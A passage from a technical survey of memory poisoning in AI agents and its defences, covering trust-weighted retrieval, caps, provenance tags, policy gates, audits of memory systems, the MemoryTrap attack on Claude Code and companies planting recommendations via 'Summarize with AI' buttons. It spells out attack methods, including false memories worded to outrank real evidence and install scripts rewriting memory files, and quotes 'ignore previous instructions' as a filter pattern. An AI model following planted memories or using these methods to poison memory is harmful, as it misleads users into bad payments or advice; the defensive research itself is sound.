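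A false statement can carry a correct provenance tag, as the fraudster's phone call to Alice showed. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) shows that tracing a claim's source can give very different results from judging its truth. The study compared a grader that judged each sentence with a trace that looked for copied text, citations of false sources and declared false beliefs. With Llama, the trace missed 1,524 false assertions, because a claim can repeat a falsehood without naming its source. With another family of models, the trace flagged 839 entries that asserted nothing false and 405 that did.

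### Why ranking by trust level failed

Since the screen cannot recognise the false memories, Aegis also tries to rank them lower at retrieval. It scores each memory by adding several weighted terms, of which two matter here:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for an untrusted memory and 0.7 for an internal one. If the other terms are equal, a true internal memory outranks a false untrusted one when

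w_s × s_true + w_t × 0.7 > w_s × s_false

where s_true and s_false are the two similarities. Rearranging this gives the largest similarity gain that the defence can withstand:

s_false − s_true < (w_t × 0.7) / w_s

With the weights Aegis shipped with, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, the limit is 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the real evidence. This was above the limit, so the defence could not stop them. Karunanidhi then tried weights of 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raise the limit to 0.245 / 0.45 = 0.544.

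| Condition | Correct answers | Share of context that was false | False memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no ranking by trust | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, stronger weights | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

The default setting made no detectable difference to accuracy. The stronger setting helped, but the memory still provided little more than half the benefit it had before the attack.

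### How the stronger setting shuts out honest sources

The stronger setting puts every untrusted memory 0.245 points behind an internal one, while similarity to the question adds at most 0.45. An untrusted memory with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405. An internal memory with a similarity of only 0.36 scores 0.162 + 0.245 = 0.407 and outranks it. In 250 exchanges with the same user, there will often be 15 internal memories with a similarity of at least 0.36, which is enough to fill the context.

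Karunanidhi tested this with two more versions of the store. In one, he marked about 19% of the memories, all harmless, as untrusted and added the same false memories as before, while the real evidence stayed internal. With the stronger weights, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0%. He treats 70.0% as an upper bound because part of the gain came from removing harmless but irrelevant memories that could have distracted the model.

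The other version had no attack, but the evidence needed for each answer was untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. The evidence reached the model for none of the 120 questions, and the model declined to answer in 96.2% of its responses. Declining is safer than making a confident mistake, but declining this often makes the memory almost useless. The defence also gives an attacker another option, because any true fact that enters through an untrusted channel effectively disappears.

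Few real stores would have all their evidence in untrusted memories. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be roughly proportional, so a company that gets 10% of its evidence from untrusted sources would lose about 10% of the answers it could otherwise give. If the supplier announces a new notice period only on its website, the answer to Bob's question would be among those lost.

The stronger setting suppressed genuine evidence more than false memories. In the original attack, false memories still took about 1.3 of every 15 places, because they matched the questions more closely than genuine evidence did. The formula compares only two memories, so a false memory can rank below the best internal memory and still make the top 15.

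Karunanidhi concludes that this way of combining trust and similarity has no usable setting. Any trust weight strong enough to stop the attack must outweigh a similarity gain of 0.32, so it will also rank honest untrusted evidence below every internal memory whose similarity score is within 0.32 of its own. The arithmetic is persuasive for a store full of related conversations, but he measured only two settings and used only one embedding model (which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings). Another model might spread the similarities differently.

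### A cap on untrusted context

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust term with a cap on the share of the retrieved context that untrusted memories may fill. With a limit of three places in 15, for example, the system could fill 12 places with the best internal memories and three with the best untrusted ones. False untrusted memories could then fill at most three places, however closely they matched the question, and accurate ones would no longer have to outrank internal memories to be retrieved. He has not built or tested the cap.

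Judging by his own figures, the limit would probably have to be very tight. The three false memories took only 20% of the context, so a limit of three places in 15 would have let them all in. A limit of one place would still admit the highest-ranked false memory, which would displace any honest untrusted evidence that matched the question less closely. The limit would therefore be more useful for keeping outside information available when there is no attack than for stopping this attack. It also depends on correct trust labels.

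A single false item can mislead a model. In Zhang and Stadie's forecasting tests, one invented article among five passages reversed 74 to 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it. Putting a genuine article beside it made no difference.

Some defences work better when only one false passage gets through. RobustRAG, for example, produces separate answers from separate groups of passages and then combines them. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that attacks on RobustRAG and a similar defence succeeded 22.8% of the time with one hostile passage in the context, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. It might therefore be worth combining a cap of one place with a defence of this kind.

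Zhang and Stadie tested a defence similar to the cap, based on RobustRAG. They split the archive into eight parts, made one forecast from each and reported the median. One invented article could affect only one forecast, and the reversal rate fell from 82% to 14%. But four articles telling the same story from different angles could end up in several parts, and these raised the rate to 38%.

Adding the fabrication filter to each part stopped attacks using four articles, whether invented or altered. Sixteen copies of an article with one altered fact still reversed 18% of forecasts, compared with the 9% that changed when the researchers reran the undefended system. The combined defence discarded 39% of the genuine passages, changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack and needed 48 model calls per forecast. The tests used news archives, so the rates may differ for an agent's memory, but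 a company controls its own memory store and could divide it in the same way.

*SMSR* (2026) takes random samples from the retrieved memories, so a false memory gains nothing from being ranked first. Suppose the system retrieves 20 memories and draws five of them for each run. With one false memory in the 20, a quarter of the runs will include it. With three, the share of runs that include at least one is

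1 − C(17, 5) / C(20, 5) = 60%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A majority of runs is then contaminated. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which instead selects the most robust subset of the retrieved texts, also works only while the number of poisoned texts stays below a threshold. Repeating a claim is cheap, so a company using any of these methods would have to limit how many memories can come from one source.

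### Showing the source to the model

If an untrusted memory does enter the context, the system can label it and let the model decide how much weight to give it. Such labels do affect models. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 language models preferred claims from more credible sources when two sources disagreed, although repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested four models by adding a claim that competed with the correct basis for an action. The claim lowered the model's score for that action by 2.08 when marked as trusted and by 1.10 when marked as untrusted, so the untrusted label roughly halved the claim's influence but still left it considerable.

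*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that confident wording mattered more than the source. Five models decided whether to grant access to a user whose memory entry falsely described her as an administrator. They wrongly granted access in 81% of cases when the entry stated this as a plain fact, and also in 81% when it cited a forged "system of record". Attributing the claim to a user made a clear difference to only one model. When the entry said she was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%.

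Kwon also tried adding the label "unverified" to a false memory that Mem0 had rewritten as a confident fact. Wrongful access fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. But when the memory was correct, the same label made one model unnecessarily refer 74% of decisions to a person. The scenarios were few and artificial, so they show what can influence a model but not how often such mistakes happen in real use.

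These results may differ from those in *Whose Facts Win?* because Kwon's models usually had only one claim in memory. A label can help a model choose between two notice periods, but if the false one is the only one in memory, the model has to use it or decline to answer. The authority labels that Zhan and colleagues tested worked much better, but they specified which actions a memory could authorise, and Bob isn't asking the assistant to take any action when he asks about the notice period.

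### Checking the memory against another record

The agent did best in Kwon's tests when it could also check a second source, an official directory with the user's real role. With the directory, all three models made every decision correctly and referred nothing to a person. The directory was always right, however, so the test doesn't show what happens if the second source is out of date or has copied the same error.

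The second source would be the signed contract for Bob and the Spotify account for the playlists. Some facts, including many preferences and the latest news, have no such record. The agent can ask the user about a preference.

Checking every memory would be slow and expensive. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that the need for a check depends on what the agent is about to do, and that a check is useless if its result could not change the decision. The notice period matters a great deal when Bob is about to renew the contract, but hardly at all when he wants a list of suppliers. To apply this rule to ordinary answers, the agent would have to recognise which ones Bob is likely to act on, and he may not say why he is asking.

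*PerMIT* (2026) describes a stricter design that, like CaMeL, hides untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's work, but releases a memory to that model after a confirmation step. A false notice period can't influence the plan before it is confirmed, however well it matches the question. But confirmation depends on the evidence behind it, and Bob may approve the wrong figure if he doesn't open the contract.

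### Why attack success needs a measure of utility beside it

Karunanidhi's results also show why attack success rate alone is a poor guide. The store with untrusted evidence contained no poison, so no attack could succeed, yet the defence removed nearly all of the memory's value. He therefore recommends measuring the share of normal accuracy that remains. In the original attack, this share was 35% (30.0 / 85.0) without a defence and 56% with the stronger weights.

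Refusing to answer can also make a defence look good. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) compares defences for a system that answers questions about building rules. One configuration reduced attack success to zero, but it answered only 20% of questions and got 16.7% right. Another filtered out poison at retrieval. It let 2.3% of attacks succeed, but it answered every question and got 85.7% right. Most companies would want the second, though a ranking by attack success would put the first ahead.

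Some newer benchmarks report both kinds of result. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) poisons one tool result and then counts how many later tasks the attacker influences. For agents with long chat histories, it also includes a LongMemEval question at the end to test whether the memory still works. But its attacks use instructions, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of a plain false statement.

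Average accuracy can hide harm too. In the forecasts that Zhang and Stadie scored, average accuracy was 48% without the false article and 52% with it. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed in the wrong direction, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point in the right one. The attacker's guesses were right about half the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, even though the forecasts largely followed the attacker. A test of agent memory should also record how often the agent's answer matches the planted claim.

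## Are these defences enforced correctly in running systems?

Most of the tests described so far assume that the software applies its own rules. Audits of running memory systems in 2026 found places where it did not apply them, mostly because of ordinary programming mistakes. Attacks on commercial products also show that hostile text can reach memory without passing through the defences.

### A record the agent should not have been able to read

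*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports tests of MemClaw, a memory service for companies that run many agents. Three of the paper's five authors work for the vendor, Caura.ai, and the paper acknowledges that the tests were not an independent audit. The researchers sent requests to the live service and compared its replies with its access rules.

MemClaw divides each tenant's agents into groups and gives every agent an access level from 0 to 3. Level 1 agents can write to their own group's memory, level 2 agents can also read other groups' memory, and level 3 agents can also write to it. On 30 May 2026, a level 1 test agent that had the identifier of another group's record requested that record. MemClaw should have refused the request, but it returned the record.

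The gateway that receives each request correctly identified the agent from its credential and discarded any identity the agent supplied. But the code that fetched a single record checked only that the agent and the record belonged to the same tenant. It ignored the agent's identity, group and access level, and the record's scope, so an agent could read any of its tenant's records if it had the record's identifier.

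The developers fixed the fault the next day by applying the filter that the search function already used. In a repeat test, MemClaw refused all 36 attempts by level 1 agents to read another group's records. It allowed all 36 attempts by level 2 agents and all 12 attempts by agents to read their own group's records. A refusal now looks the same as the reply for a record that doesn't exist, so an agent can't use refusals to find out which identifiers are real.

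The evidence on searches is mixed, and the repeat test did not cover them. In one of the original tests, 72 of 164 searches for agents without access returned the protected record. These searches used a key that can read the whole tenant's memory, so this isn't clearly a breach, but the group filter did not reliably narrow the results. In another test, none of 80 searches from other groups returned the record.

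According to the paper, MemClaw rejects requests from one tenant for another tenant's records. However, all the paper's measurements come from a single tenant, and it leaves tests between tenants for future work. The boundary that matters most to companies sharing the service with competitors is therefore still unmeasured.

Provenance records did better. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four memories, in which each memory after the first linked to the one it came from. They could trace every chain back to its start and found the correct writer at each step, typically in about 0.3 seconds per step. The test software supplied the links, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves parent records, but not that an agent would record the right parents when it summarises its own memories.

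### When a correction looks like a duplicate

The tests also showed that MemClaw runs two checks in the wrong order. It is supposed to mark an old memory as out of date when a new one contradicts it, but it first rejects any new memory that is too similar to an existing one. "The supplier's account is 12345678" and "The supplier's account is 87654321" are almost the same sentence, so MemClaw might reject the second as a duplicate before checking whether it contradicts the first.

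In tests with 200 pairs of contradictory statements, MemClaw refused 206 of the 400 writes. In the 90 pairs where it accepted both statements, it always retired the older one. The test sentences were repetitive, which probably caused some of the refusals, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use. The refusals still matter for poisoning, because a false account number that arrives first could block the correct one. The paper suggests checking for contradictions first when a memory has a structured subject and value.

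### A fact without an owner

The fact with an empty owner field, described earlier, came from Engram, an open-source memory system. Its developer, Youwang Deng, documents the fault in an appendix to *Entity-Collision*. Suppose Alice wrote a private note about a meeting. During consolidation, Engram extracted a short fact from the note, such as whom she was meeting and where, but did not pass on Alice's identity, so the new fact had no owner. Engram treated memories without an owner as shared system knowledge, so another user, Bob, could find the fact by searching for the name of the person Alice was meeting.

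Deng fixed this with one line of code that copies the owner from the original note to the extracted fact. A new test extracts facts from Alice's and Bob's notes in the same batch and checks that each fact keeps the right owner. A safer default would also have prevented the leak. Lum and Zhang's kernel, for example, keeps a memory private if its sharing policy is missing.

Bob never opened Alice's note, so access checks on the original notes could not have caught the error. The extracted fact was also often easier to find than the note, because extraction turns loose text into a short, structured statement.

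### Leaks that reveal no text

Deng's audit found several other steps that used everyone's memories before checking who was asking:

- **Merging.** When two memories were nearly identical, Engram hid the one it considered less important, even if they belonged to different users. One user's notes could therefore make another's disappear from searches.
- **Duplicate checks.** Engram silently dropped a new note from Bob if it closely matched one of Alice's. Bob could write down a guess and then search for it. If his own note was missing, he could infer that someone else had stored something similar.
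- **Ranking.** Engram ranked everyone's memories together, then removed those that the user could not read. If Bob's private notes filled the list of candidates, Alice got no results even when her own notes matched.

A fourth leak came from query expansion, in which the system adds words from its first results to the search. Engram added a word only if its rarity was at least 0.5, using the formula

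rarity = 1 − (memories containing the word / all memories)

Suppose Alice has four notes, one of which mentions a project called Apollo. The rarity of "Apollo" is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so Engram can add the word. Bob then writes 50 private notes about Apollo. If Engram counts everyone's notes, the rarity falls to 1 − 51/54, or about 0.06, and Engram leaves the word out. Bob's notes can therefore change Alice's search results even though she never sees them.

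Deng closed these leaks by limiting each step to memories that the current user may read. Engram still stores some general patterns for all users. By default, anyone who learns a pattern's identifier can retire it for everyone, though an optional setting requires two or more people to agree. Deng accepts this risk because Engram is meant for a single organisation. These are a developer's findings about one system, so they are weak evidence of how common such leaks are elsewhere.

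### A second system with the same ranking fault

Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, who developed *memorywire*, found the ranking fault independently. One of memorywire's storage modules picks the closest matches from the whole database before it filters them by agent. During a benchmark that kept memories for many questions in one database, memories for other questions filled the list, and the agent found nothing. Munirathinam did not change the module but gave each question its own database file for the benchmark, which amounts to using physically separate stores.

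The same paper lists risks that remain in memorywire. The software can hold a new memory until a person approves it, but this option is off by default. A caller with an agent's identifier can eventually extract everything that agent has stored, because searches are unlimited. The software itself only adds entries to its audit log, but anyone who can write to the database file can delete them.

The main risk for a service with several tenants is that all reviewers share one token. If two companies use the same review interface, the token doesn't show which company a reviewer works for, so the interface can't restrict reviewers to their own company's agents. Munirathinam plans to give each reviewer a separate identity and a list of the agents they may manage.

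### Checking every path and every derived record

MemClaw and Engram both had working access checks, but some code bypassed them or created records that the checks could not protect. A system therefore has to check the full scope whenever it reads, ranks, merges or removes a memory, including in the background. Each derived memory must also inherit its scope from its sources.

A test result should also state which ways of reading memory it covers. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a paper on another memory system, reports no leaks of personal memories between tenants in 200 trials. It limits the claim to two ways of reading memory and includes a control to confirm that the test could detect a leak. MemClaw might have passed a similar test of its search function while its code for fetching single records was still faulty.

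### Deleted memories that come back

Deletion can fail in a similar way if a system removes a memory but keeps the records it came from. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) tested this in Willow, a personal-agent runtime. The researchers deleted an itinerary entry and confirmed that it was gone from the database, but an entry appeared again after 11 minutes of inactivity. The original records were still there, and the system could extract the same fact from them again.

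If an administrator deletes the false account number, the next consolidation could bring it back from Alice's old session in the same way. Willow's procedure for forgetting a whole person also clears summaries, cancels background work and moves the marker that shows how far extraction has read. The researchers tested only the deletion of a single entry, so their result doesn't show whether the full procedure works.

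Munirathinam tested whether provenance helps with this kind of repair. A benchmark called PurgeBench planted 30 harmful entries in memorywire's own store and compared seven ways of cleaning it up. Its score is

recovery = H(harmful entries removed, useful entries kept) × resistance to re-emergence

where H is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either quantity is zero. Deleting everything or doing nothing therefore scores zero. Deleting every memory from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best result. A procedure based on content detectors scored only 0.036, because the harmful entries read like ordinary facts.

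The best procedure failed when a harmful instruction was part of a legitimate memory from a trusted source. None of the automatic methods could remove such an instruction without destroying the useful fact stored with it, so memorywire's recovery tool sends these memories to a person. Munirathinam built both the system and the benchmark, and the test was small, but its results support keeping source records even when they can't prevent an attack.

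### MemoryTrap and Claude Code

MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code described earlier, reached memory without using the agent's normal way of saving it. According to Cisco, whose researchers found the flaw, it worked as follows:

1. A developer downloads a software project and asks Claude Code to set it up.
2. Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs. The developer agrees and accepts a prompt asking whether to trust the project.
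3. One package contains a script that runs automatically during installation, with the developer's own permissions.
4. The script overwrites the memory files for every project on the computer. It also changes a global setting so that text of the attacker's choosing enters the model's context with each new request.

At the time, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as authoritative. The script could also turn automatic memory back on at every launch, even if the developer had disabled it. In a demonstration, when the researchers asked the compromised agent where to store a secret key, it recommended putting the key in the project's shared source code and gave no warning.

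The attack crossed the boundary between one project and all the developer's other projects. Habler told Help Net Security that a poisoned memory can also spread to other users, but the published demonstration stayed on one developer's computer. Colleagues could still be affected if they used insecure code that the agent had recommended.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduces the risk, because memory files no longer have the same authority over the model. The change doesn't stop an installation script from editing the files. Anthropic told the researchers that it fully trusts the computer's user, including scripts that run as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

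In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Habler calls the change the right fix for the path his team found. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and Habler co-leads its work on memory poisoning. He is still concerned about other agents that trust their memories, summaries and settings without checking them.

Separate memory for each project didn't help, because the installation script had permission to write to all the memory files. A check inside the agent's memory tool would not have helped either, since the script never called that tool. Running installation scripts in a sandbox without access to the memory files would have blocked this route.

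Signatures of the kind AWS recommends could also have helped by revealing that another program had changed a memory file. This works only if the script can't reach the signing key and the agent refuses files without a valid signature. A policy gate on the agent's actions would have done little in the demonstration, because the harm was in the agent's advice.

TechRadar reports that memory poisoning has also been demonstrated against ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The ChatGPT and Gemini cases date from 2024 and 2025, so the problem was public well before the MemoryTrap research on Claude Code.

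### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of misuse outside research involves marketing. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember them favourably. The button is presented as a way to summarise a page, but it opens the user's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt that also asks it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

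Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links from email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Several could have used ready-made tools advertised as a way to improve a website's presence in AI answers.

These prompts don't need to cross a boundary between users. Suppose Bob clicks such a button on a supplier's website. The assistant saves the recommendation in Bob's own namespace, and it may influence him when he later asks which supplier to choose. Microsoft also warns that if the assistant trusts a website, it may trust comments strangers have posted there.

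Provenance tags could make the problem worse if the system assigns them carelessly. Text from a link arrives in the box where Bob normally types, so a system may record it as his own message and give it the highest trust level. Under the payment rules described earlier, anything at that level can justify a payment. The system should treat text from a link as untrusted, even if Bob clicks the button that sends it.

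A write-time check is more likely to catch these prompts than a plain false statement, because they contain explicit commands to remember something. The assistant could also show Bob the exact memory and ask him to approve it before saving. A policy gate would usually not help, since a biased recommendation involves no tool call.

Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot, including filters for known injection patterns, separation of user instructions from outside content, and settings that let users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. They advise companies to search their email and chat for links that contain memory commands. Such a search can identify people who may have clicked, but the only way to tell whether the command worked is to check their saved memories.

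### How much misuse is documented

Microsoft's figures count attempts and don't show how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the recommendations or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result. Its example of an executive who commits millions to a supplier after clicking a button is hypothetical. Microsoft also found that results varied between assistants and over time, so a prompt that worked on one product may have failed on another.

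The count could also leave out many cases because it came from links in email traffic. It would not include a hostile document that a user uploaded or a web page that an agent found on its own. A successful attack may be hard to recognise because the user sees only an ordinary recommendation, possibly weeks after the click.

In November 2026, O'Flaherty still described memory poisoning mainly as a danger that researchers were warning about. The public record shows only that businesses have tried to influence assistants' memories on a noticeable scale, and that researchers have demonstrated that more harmful attacks can work. It does not yet include a well-documented case of a criminal using a poisoned memory to steal money, as in the example of Bob's payment.

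## What the defences cost and what they achieve together

Attacks on a company's agent memory may be rare, so its defences will mostly process harmless memories. Their effect on those memories matters to the company, as does the number of attacks they stop.

### The cost when nobody is attacking

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured this cost for four simple defences. An agent using Mem0 stored memories from five long LoCoMo conversations and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each set-up three times, changing only the defence between set-ups. The conversations contained no attacks, so everything a defence blocked was a false alarm.

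Three of the defences acted before the agent saved anything. Sanitisation searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", provenance checking blocked messages that did not come from the user, and anomaly detection used the agent's own model to judge whether each message was suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, acted at retrieval and used the model to judge whether to trust each of the ten memories found for a question.

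| Defence | Stage | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Write | +0.7 points | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance check | Write | +0.8 points | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Write | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Reranker | Retrieval | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| All four | Both | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 0.4% at write, 1.3% at retrieval |

Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The gain of 4.7 points also doesn't mean that anomaly detection helps. Blocking one message changes what Mem0 extracts from later ones, and ordinary variation between stores moved the score for one conversation by 9 points even when the defence blocked nothing.

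The extra tokens all came from extra model calls. Anomaly detection made one call per message, or 750 per run, and the reranker made one per retrieved memory, or 2,550 per run. With all four defences on, the extra token use was the sum of the two. Sanitisation and provenance checking ran as ordinary code and used no tokens.

The reranker also loses information, and this loss can be missed when only accuracy is measured. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. It judged each memory without access to the question or the original message, and it often rejected the same memory again for later questions. In a review of 50 rejected memories, only two had content that justified the rejection. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but losing them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. Bhowmik suggests giving the reranker the question and the original message,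 which would use more tokens.

An earlier version of the paper attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the reranker. In that version, the agents with and without the reranker ran on different models, and the change of model alone explained 2.9 of those points.

The zero loss measured for provenance checking is weak evidence of how the check would affect an agent's work in practice. LoCoMo doesn't record where messages came from, so the test treated them all as the user's and the check had nothing to block. Losses were larger where labels did affect an agent's work, as with the named owners in the login tests, TMA-NM without endorsement and Aegis's stronger trust weights.

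Bhowmik did not test a policy gate either. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that uses provenance to block actions. The defence refused at least one action in six of 11 legitimate scenarios. Converting a file, for example, can produce the same pattern of data movement as stealing it. *AGATE* does not report how many of the tasks failed as a result.

### Testing tags and a gate together

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* tests a combination of defences. Its system, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), stores a tag with each memory, and a gate reads the tag before an action. PPMF uses six trust levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system.

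PPMF's main rule is that rewriting a memory may preserve information but may not increase its authority. For a claim q in memory m, the rule is

auth(q, m) ≤ min {auth(o) : o supports q}

where auth is the trust level and each o is something the agent originally observed. A claim can have no more authority than the least trusted observation behind it. Because the rule applies to single claims, a summary that merges Alice's note about Tuesday deliveries with the false account number does not lower trust in the delivery day. Only an event recorded by the system, such as Bob confirming that account for that kind of action, can raise the number's authority.

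When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code identifies which memories supplied the action's details. It uses memory identifiers if the agent provides them, and otherwise matches items such as account numbers and web addresses. If several memories match, the code applies the trust level of the least trusted one. If the match is unclear, it treats every retrieved memory as a possible source. External information is enough to justify a search, but payments, emails and password changes need support from information the user has confirmed.

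The researchers compared PPMF with each half of the design. "Labelled memory alone" means summaries whose text mentions the source, but no code enforces these labels. "Gate alone" means PPMF's gate using ordinary summaries, with no reliable record of sources or confirmations. The table gives attack success, followed, where available, by the share of legitimate actions wrongly blocked.

| Test cases and model that wrote the memories | No defence | Labelled memory alone | Gate alone | Both |
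|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios, Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 96.7% | 0%, blocked 100% | 0%, blocked 0% |
| Invented scenarios, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0%, blocked 100% | 0%, blocked 0% |
| AgentDojo scenarios, Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 21.9% | 0%, blocked 8.3% | 0%, blocked 0% |
| Recorded AgentDojo runs | 100% | 0% | 0%, blocked 100% | 0%, blocked 0% |

Labelled memory alone was no safer than no defence, except in the last row, where the paper attributes the zero to how the researchers converted the recordings. The paper gives no utility figure for this condition. The gate alone stopped every attack but usually blocked all legitimate actions too, because it had no record that the user had confirmed them.

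The 8.3% in the third row probably makes the gate alone look more useful than it was. In the same kind of scenario with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, the gate alone wrongly blocked only 4.2% of legitimate actions, but the agent completed none of them. Even without a defence, the agent completed only 4.2%, apparently because the ordinary summaries had lost details it needed. With PPMF, the agent completed all of them, so some of the gain in this scenario comes from better summaries rather than the gate.

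The researchers also tried a simpler filter that screened labelled memories before an action but did not match trust levels to the action's risk. In all four rows, it stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate actions. The results support combining reliable labels with code that enforces them, but they don't show that PPMF's full set of risk rules was necessary.

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, gives another reason not to leave enforcement to the model. An attacker had installed a malicious tool and planted a memory claiming that the user had already approved it. Without that memory, the model failed to refuse in 90.6% of runs, and a label telling it to inspect the tool's code before use cut that to 9.4%. With the label still in place, adding the false memory raised the rate to 61.7%. A warning that past records were unverified then lowered it to 4.4%, but models differed in whether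 they followed the label or the memory.

### What generated test cases can show

PPMF's test sets were mostly small. Each set of invented scenarios had 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, and each set of AgentDojo scenarios had 96 and 24. The recorded runs provided 629 attacks and 97 legitimate actions. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, so the true attack success rate for similar cases is probably below about 0.5%.

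The legitimate high-risk actions all came with the recorded confirmation that the gate requires. Completing all of them shows that the code follows its rule, but not how often a real company would have the right confirmation on file. In a further test with 20 distracting memories added, the system retrieved ten memories and the agent completed only 79.4% of legitimate actions, because the search sometimes missed the memory containing the confirmation. Retrieving 20 memories raised the completion rate to 99.0%.

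The gate adds very little delay. In a small trial with a working memory store, PPMF added about 0.15 milliseconds per case. Confirmations probably take users more time, but the researchers did not measure this. They also did not test memory shared between users or tenants, so the results don't cover Alice and Bob's common pool.

### The false account number in a combined system

Suppose the company uses all the main defences and keeps a shared pool of supplier details for finance staff. Alice's assistant reads the attacker's page and saves the false account number. The system has seven chances to protect Bob:

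1. The namespace check keeps the number in Alice's private memory unless something moves it into the pool. If the system identifies the wrong user or loses the owner field, Bob's search may find the number even though nobody shared it.
2. The write check compares the number with the supplier's existing record before admitting it to the pool. A new supplier has no record, and an injection detector sees only an ordinary fact. A rule against taking payment details from web pages would still reject it. If the check fails, the false number becomes available to everyone in finance.
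3. The provenance tag marks the number as external. If the code wrongly records it as Alice's own message, every later check that relies on the tag will trust it.
4. The summary step merges the number with Alice's accurate notes, and the new record must keep the external label for the number. If the label disappears, a cautious gate will treat the source as unknown and ask Bob, while a gate that trusts unlabelled memories will allow the payment.
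5. When Bob asks to pay the supplier, retrieval can exclude the number or rank it below trusted records. If it fails, the model sees the false number and may propose the payment, but no money has moved yet.
6. The policy gate sees that the account number is external and holds the payment. If the rules check only who is asking and which tool the agent is using, or if the agent can reach the bank directly, the money goes to the attacker.
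7. The approval request shows Bob the exact number and its source. He can then call the supplier on a number he already has. If he approves without checking, the attacker gets paid even though every earlier label was correct.

The fourth step requires choosing between safety and usefulness. *Kairos* (2026) describes tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem, so its system gives anything the agent writes the combined labels of everything the agent has read. Alice's accurate notes then become untrusted too. PPMF's rule for single claims is more precise, but it needs a reliable way to match each claim to its source.

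Studies of permission prompts suggest that the last step, user review, often fails. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

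These findings come mostly from general agents and coding tools, and people may take more care with payments. The company can help by showing the old and new account numbers side by side. It could also have Bob grant permission for one verified supplier account, so he doesn't need an "Always Allow" button for all payments.

### Two errors that may never reach the gate

Suppose Alice tells the assistant to count an invoice as overdue only after 60 days, because her suppliers allow it. Bob's suppliers allow 30. If the rule stays in Alice's namespace, it cannot affect him. If it reaches the shared pool, the write check finds no attack, and the tag correctly shows that a trusted user wrote it. A careful summary would keep Alice's name and the suppliers the rule covers, but if either detail is lost, Bob's list of overdue invoices will be too short. He may pay late without the assistant proposing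 any action for the gate to check.

The false notice period from the supplier's website gets past the gate in the same way, because Bob asks only for advice. Namespace isolation doesn't stop it, because it is already in his own namespace. Its external tag may remain through every summary without changing the answer he gets.

Storing statements by third parties as claims instead of facts can help a little here. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory that did this, and the agent never asserted a planted claim as true in 42 trials using 14 different questions. The test was too small to show how well the method works against a determined attacker. For Bob, the assistant might say that the website gives 30 days, instead of stating that the notice period is 30 days. That is more honest, but he still has to check the contract.

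### Why the success rates cannot be multiplied

If a retrieval filter and a policy gate each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 1%. This is correct only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates of defences A and B, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of missing a particular attack. If A and B tend to miss the same attacks, the covariance of θ_A and θ_B is positive, and the combined miss rate is higher than Q_A × Q_B.

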